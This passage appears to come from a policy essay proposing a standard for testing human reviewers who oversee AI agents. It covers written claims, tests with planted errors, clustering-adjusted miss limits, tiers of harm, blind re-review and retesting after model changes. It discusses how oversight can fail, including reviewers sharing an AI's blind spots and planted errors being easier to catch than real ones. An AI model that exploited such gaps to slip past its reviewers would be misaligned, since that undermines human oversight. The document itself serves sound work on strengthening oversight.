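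1. The company writes down what it claims: which errors, which reviewers, what workload, what maximum miss and false alarm rates, and compared with what.
2. Before launch, it tests real reviewers at a realistic prevalence, follows a plan it has already published, and reports an upper limit that allows for clustering.
3. Until it has data from real use, it discounts the result.
4. If the harm could be severe, an independent team repeats the test.
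5. After launch, the company plants errors in live work and has a sample of decisions reviewed again blind.
6. It tests again when the model, the screen, the staff or the workload changes.
7. It decides in advance what it will do if the reviewers fail.

### Writing the claim

Suppose the company with the AI agents now uses a filter to send reviewers only the 1,000 riskiest of the 10,000 daily actions, such as payments and deletions. The filter would need its own test, but if all ten harmful actions are among those 1,000, one in 100 of the actions reviewers see is harmful. Suppose also that each action takes a minute to check and that a large group of employees take turns reviewing.

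The company wants to claim that they miss at most 5% of harmful actions. Nobody could test that until the company says more, for example:

> Trained employees who review up to 60 actions an hour, for up to two hours at a time, miss at most 5% of unauthorised payments, deletions and disclosures of customer data. They wrongly block at most 3% of harmless actions. Without their review, all these harmful actions would go through.

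If false alarms reached the limit, reviewers would block about 30 harmless actions a day. Workload matters because people may miss more when they review faster or for longer. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites similar advice for safety alarms, which is that a plant should state and verify the workload and performance it claims for its operators.

The claim should also state what reviewers see and when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the request only notifies the reviewer. Responsibilities need to be clear too. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would blur between the two people formally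 in charge of oversight.

An oversight claim covers only the kinds of error it names. Chemical engineers have a strict version of this rule. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives an operator no credit for responding to an alarm if the response requires diagnosing a novel fault. Likewise, an AI company should get no credit for catching errors that its reviewers have never learned to recognise. For the most advanced models, that may exclude many of the errors people worry about most.

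Some harms can't be tested by planting wrong outputs, as Langer and colleagues rightly object in the case of fairness. If an AI ranks job applicants, often nobody can say whether a particular ranking was unfair, so the employer can't state a miss rate. The employer can instead claim that the gap between men's and women's selection rates is no wider with the AI and its reviewers than without the AI. The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending made this kind of comparison.

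Such a test needs about 1,560 independent decisions with the AI and as many without it to detect a fall in women's selection rate from 50% to 45% with 80% power. Because the test doesn't show which errors the reviewers caught, a risk assessment shouldn't use it to credit them with any numerical reduction in risk. Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people, and involve an algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

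### Three levels of harm

The evidence required should depend on the worst harm that a missed error could plausibly cause. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, provides a precedent in its *Evidence standards tables* for digital health products. The tables divide products into three tiers, and three of the nine design standards don't apply to the lowest tier.

| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
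|---|---|---|---|
| What a missed error could do | Cause a nuisance that the company can undo | Cost someone money, data or an opportunity | Kill someone, or badly harm many people |
| Example | A clumsy email | An unauthorised payment | A wrong drug dose |
| Evidence before launch | Written claim | Written claim and published test | The same, plus a successful repeat by an independent team |
| Evidence after launch | 30 planted errors a year | Regular planted errors and blind re-review | The same, checked by outside auditors |
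| Most that the company may credit to the reviewer | Twofold reduction in risk | Tenfold | Tenfold |

The company shouldn't choose its own level of evidence unchecked, because a lower one saves it money. How easily it can undo any harm is a good guide to the right level. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how much a machine may do unsupervised, because an error that can be reversed leads to an expense rather than lasting harm.

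The twofold credit follows a precedent for alarms. If a plant hasn't shown that its alarm system performs acceptably, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* recommends assuming that the response fails at least half the time. Even that may be too generous for AI, since users who switch on automatic approval catch nothing. This is why reviewers are tested on the 30 planted errors. If they miss no more than ten, and their judgments are independent, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least half of such errors.

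The process industry usually applies the tenfold limit to operators. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, estimate that people fail to respond correctly to an alarm about 5% of the time in ideal conditions, and engineers normally round this up to 10%. But HSE accepts that operators may achieve a 1% failure rate with exceptional care, and *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit while others allow a hundredfold reduction in risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any alarm credited with more than a tenfold reduction as a full safety system that includes the operator.

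AI adds another reason to stop at ten. If one harmful action in 50 is of a kind that reviewers nearly always miss, their overall miss rate is about 2% even if they catch everything else. A test could easily leave out such a rare kind of error. A hundredfold credit would therefore depend on the company having thought of every important way its AI could fail.

Claims that oversight prevents severe harm require more evidence than claims that it prevents serious harm, because a mistaken claim would do more damage. Meeting this higher standard does not justify giving the mechanism more credit for reducing risk, and other safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection.

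### Thirty reviewers and 300 errors

An unauthorised payment is a serious harm, so the company needs a test before launch. It chooses 30 employees at random from those who will act as reviewers. Each checks 1,000 actions, including ten planted errors, on the real screen over several days. The company uses 300 different errors, 100 of each kind in the claim, so the result doesn't depend on a few easy ones.

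Asking reviewers how well they think they did would be easier but unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem.

The company must also settle its design before the test. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a good procedure for this. A company uses one set of cases to decide which of an agent's outputs people should review, then freezes that policy and tests it on cases it hasn't used. The policy qualifies only if the confidence limit, not just the average, meets the target. The calculation must also allow for clusters, such as several cases from one patient.

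Chatrath and colleagues tested two AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. The systems were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76% accuracy overall, people had to review 39.2% of one system's answers and 29.6% of the other's. An AI's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much human review it needs.

Their framework lets a company assume how often reviewers are right, and calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which the whole system would still qualify. Suppose an AI handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right. For the whole system to be right 76% of the time, reviewers must get at least 67% of the remaining cases right, before adding any statistical margin. This is useful for setting a target, but the standard proposed here would require the company to measure whether its reviewers reach it.

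Publishing the plan stops the company from repeating the test until it gets a good result. If reviewers really miss 5% of errors, they have up to a 5% chance of passing one test, but up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The plan also has to specify ρ in advance, the correlation among a single reviewer's judgments.

With ρ = 0.1 and ten errors per reviewer, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 judgments are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. If no reviewer misses an error, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.9%. The limit for each of the three kinds of error is about 3.6%, which also supports the claim.

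The 30,000 reviews take 500 hours. At $50 an hour that is $25,000, and somebody also has to write 300 convincing harmful actions.

### When reviewers miss some

A perfect score is unlikely even from good reviewers. To allow for clustering, the company can divide both the judgments and the misses by the design effect before it calculates the limit. This is an approximation, and it gives these results:

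| Errors missed, out of 300 | Upper limit if ρ = 0.1 | Upper limit if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 9.7% |

The reviewers can miss six errors and still pass if ρ = 0.1, but they fail after a single miss if ρ = 0.4. The company therefore has a strong incentive to assume a low ρ, and a regulator should ask it to justify its value using earlier tests of similar reviewers. If the results show more clustering than the plan assumed, the company should recalculate with the higher value.

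It also matters who missed the errors. If one person missed all six, the company has probably found someone who needs more training. But it can't drop that person from the results and report a clean test of the other 29, because the claim covers everyone who will act as a reviewer, and some of the employees the company didn't test may be just as weak. The company could add an entry test to screen out weak reviewers, but it would then have to rerun the main test with people who passed.

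Good reviewers can fail by bad luck. With ρ = 0.1, they have about a 90% chance of passing if their true miss rate is 1%, but only about a 60% chance if it is 2%, which is still well within the claim. Testing 60 people instead of 30 would raise the 60% chance to nearly 90% and double the cost. The company has to choose how many people to test before the test begins.

### What a richer mix of errors saves and costs

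Nearly all of the 500 hours go on harmless actions. The company can save most of them by making errors more common:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Reviews needed for 300 errors | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 2 | 600 | 10 |

The saving is large, but people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the company's reviewers became less ready to object by as much as the radiologists did in the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, a limit of 1.9% from the ten-hour test would correspond to about 8% at work. A shift as large as the one in Wolfe's baggage experiment would raise it to about 13%. The claim of 5% would be wrong even though the reviewers had caught all 300 errors. The ten-hour test would also include only 300 harmless actions, too few to measure a low false alarm rate precisely.

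The quicker test can still rule out a bad design, though the company shouldn't treat a good result as proof that the design works. If reviewers miss 40 of 300 errors when half the actions are harmful, they will almost certainly do worse when only one in 100 is, so the company can fix the screen before spending 500 hours.

### Small firms and delays

Langer and colleagues object that testing costs too much. The objection is fair for a firm with only three reviewers, which can't test 30, and the standard can be relaxed for such firms in two ways.

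If the possible harm is minor, the firm needs no separate test. It can plant 30 errors in its ordinary work over a year.

If the harm is serious, the firm can limit its claim to the reviewers it employs. Suppose it has three, and each catches 20 out of 20 errors in a test that takes about 100 hours in total at a prevalence of 1 in 100. With ρ = 0.1, the upper limit on the miss rate for reviewers in general is about 13%. If the claim covers only those three, the limit falls to 4.9%, because the firm doesn't have to allow for differences between them and reviewers it hasn't tested. This assumes that they share the work equally and that the test runs over enough days that one bad afternoon doesn't distort it. The claim doesn't cover a new reviewer until that person has taken the test.

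Testing how people respond to alarms can take little time. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at three companies' chemical plants in which a supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator a card announcing an alarm and timed the response. Each drill took at most 15 minutes, so all 98 took no more than about 25 hours. Every operator responded correctly and in time, and staff came to like the drills.

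The drills are weaker evidence than they look. Each alarm had between 5 and 12 drills, so the upper limit on its failure rate is between 22% and 45%. Pooling all 98 drills would lower the limit to about 3%, if the responses were independent. Because the card told operators about the alarm, the drills also didn't test whether they would have noticed it, which is usually the hardest part for reviewers of AI.

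Testing also takes time, and a useful product may help people in the meantime. According to NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Phase 3 evaluation and guidance*, a NICE scheme aims to decide on promising digital therapies within six months. It recommends therapies on the condition that their developers gather the missing evidence under an agreed plan, and England's health service may help pay for pilot studies.

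The standard could work the same way when the possible harm is serious but not severe. A company could launch with a twofold credit while it completes its test, as long as its other safeguards reduce the risk enough without a larger credit. Where people could die, the objection about delay is weaker but sometimes holds, because people can also die during the wait. A hospital could add a cancer-detecting AI while keeping its usual two radiologists, and reduce their role only once it has the evidence.

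### From the test to real use

The mammography studies found that miss rates in a test can be higher or lower than in the clinic. The objection that results don't carry over from one setting to another is therefore correct, and more careful laboratory work can't fully answer it. HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) lists possible sources for a human failure rate, from a site's own records of a similar process to unsupported generic figures. A company can likewise use a vendor's test to choose a screen, but it needs results from its own reviewers to support a safety claim.

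Until it has them, the company should double the upper limit from its test. Six misses give a limit of 5%, which doubles to 10% and earns the tenfold credit. For now, the company can say that its reviewers miss at most 5% in real use only if they missed no more than one error in the test.

Doubling the miss rate measured in a test is a judgment call. In the Swedish mammography study, the original screeners missed about twice as many cancers as the test readers, and in the study by Evans and colleagues the ratio was 2.5. Part of those gaps probably arose because cancer was more common in the tests than in practice, and a test with realistic prevalence avoids this problem. But a test lasting a few days can't reproduce months of boredom. American radiologists did better in the clinic than on a test set, so doubling will sometimes be unfair to good reviewers. They can correct the estimate within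 weeks by doing well at catching errors planted in their live work.

Inflated effect sizes need a different discount. If the company chose its screen because a published experiment found an improvement, it should plan for an improvement about 40% as large as the published one, in line with the SCORE replications. It doesn't need to apply this discount to a miss rate from its own published test.

### A second team for severe harm

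Only about half of the claims in SCORE held up when other researchers retested them. That rate is too low for claims about a safeguard meant to prevent deaths. Where an oversight failure could cause severe harm, a second team should therefore repeat the whole test with new reviewers and new planted errors. Reusing the errors could repeat a flaw in the first test. For example, if the planted commands all looked slightly odd, reviewers in both tests might catch them for that reason.

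The second team must be independent of the first. Bridges and Clark don't count people in the same workgroup, including supervisors, as independent checks on each other, because trust builds quickly among people who work together. They require a separate group to share no staff with the first and to have an incentive to find and report mistakes. An auditor whose next contract depends on passing the company has the opposite incentive, so a regulator should choose the second team, even if the company pays for it.

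Requiring two passes also makes it harder for good reviewers to pass. If their true miss rate is 2%, they have about a 60% chance of passing each test with 30 people, and so less than a 40% chance of passing both. With 60 people in each test, the chance of passing both rises to about 75%. The expense is justified when lives depend on the result. A company that can't afford it can still launch if its other safeguards are strong enough even if the reviewers catch nothing.

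### Planted errors and blind reviews after launch

Once the agents are in use, the company plants five errors a day among the 1,000 risky actions. This takes five minutes a day and produces 300 judgments in 60 days. The company uses these results in place of the doubled limit from the test.

The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem's proposed coincident-failure ratio can reveal this. It divides the reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio of 1 means they catch the AI's errors as often as the others, and a higher ratio means they tend to share its blind spots.

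To estimate the ratio of the reviewers' miss rate on real errors to their miss rate on planted ones, the company needs to know which real errors they missed. It can have every risky action from five ordinary days reviewed again blind, by people who can see what each command would do to the files. This takes about 83 hours, and the five days should contain about 50 harmful actions. If the reviewers had missed 4 of those 50 (8%) but only 6 of 300 planted errors (2%), the ratio would be 4.

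Fifty errors are too few to measure the real miss rate precisely, and it could be as high as about 17%. But a ratio of 4 is a good reason to suspect that the planted errors are too easy. The company should withdraw the 5% claim, write harder errors based on the ones its reviewers missed, and measure again. If the second reviewers can't tell which actions are harmful either, this method fails and the company has no measured miss rate.

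After this first check, the company can review smaller random samples. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the AI, and asking reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. The audit matters more, because people who defer to an AI can sincerely repeat its reasons.

### When the model changes faster than the tests

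A test result applies only to the model, screen, workforce and workload that were tested. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test on unused cases after any change to the oversight policy, and Ghanem would remeasure the coincident-failure ratio whenever the model or its vendor changes.

Changes in working conditions can matter as much as a new model. Bridges and colleagues use a table of multipliers in which working days of 12 hours or more make errors five times as frequent, which would raise a miss rate of 2% to 10%. The multipliers are rough, and predictions of this kind differed widely between teams in the Halden study of nuclear operators. Still, if a backlog pushes reviewers from 60 actions an hour to 120, the company no longer has evidence for its claim.

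An updated model should be tested again, because an update can change the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, but the full 500-hour test need not be repeated each time. AI developers can reasonably object that they update their models too often for that. A company that updated its model every month would spend 6,000 hours a year on the full test.

A shorter test in live work is a reasonable compromise. The company collects errors that the new model made during development and plants ten a day, each with a different reviewer. If reviewers catch all of the first 59, which takes six days, the upper limit on their miss rate is again just below 5%. To allow for one miss, the company should plan to plant 93 errors. Until the results arrive, it credits the reviewers with only a twofold reduction.

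A company that changes its model every few days would never finish this test, so it would never earn more than the twofold credit. That seems right, since nobody would ever have measured how well its reviewers perform with the current model. The company could still release small updates freely if its other safeguards were strong enough.

### When the reviewers fail

The company should write its fallback into the plan before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to argue that the failure doesn't count. Suppose its reviewers miss 120 of the 300 errors, or 40%. The upper limit on their miss rate is about 46%, and doubling it gives 92%, so the company can't credit them with even a twofold reduction at launch.

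If the reviewers fail the test, the company should give them less credit in its safety argument, but it need not remove them. If they miss 40% of harmful actions in real use, they still stop six of the ten that would otherwise go through each day. Green also warns against responding to the failures of human oversight by leaving algorithms to run alone.

The less credit the reviewers get, the more the company's other safeguards must reduce harm. Suppose the company can tolerate ten harmful actions a year out of about 3,650. If it credits the reviewers with a tenfold reduction, its other safeguards must reduce the number by a further factor of about 37, compared with a factor of 365 if it gives the reviewers no credit.

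Ghanem calls one such safeguard an action envelope. A named person decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone, and includes only those that the organisation can undo quickly enough. The agent might be allowed to archive files but not delete them, or to pay only approved accounts. For other actions, the organisation can impose a delay, require a second check by different means, or have a person do the task without the AI.

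Automated checks need testing too. In the final of a 2025 US government competition that Ghanem describes, the finalists' AI systems, working without human help, together found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. They missed 14%, and the upper limit on that miss rate is about 24% if the flaws were independent. A company that replaced its reviewers with such a system would have to show that the system catches more of the errors covered by its oversight claim than the reviewers did.

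A company should keep weak reviewers only if they reduce total harm compared with the AI and its other safeguards alone. They may block so many harmless actions that they do more damage than they prevent, or give managers a reason to neglect better safeguards. If the company keeps them, it should tell them, its customers and its regulator the reviewers' measured miss rate, so that nobody later blames a reviewer for missing errors that the company knew its reviewers often missed.
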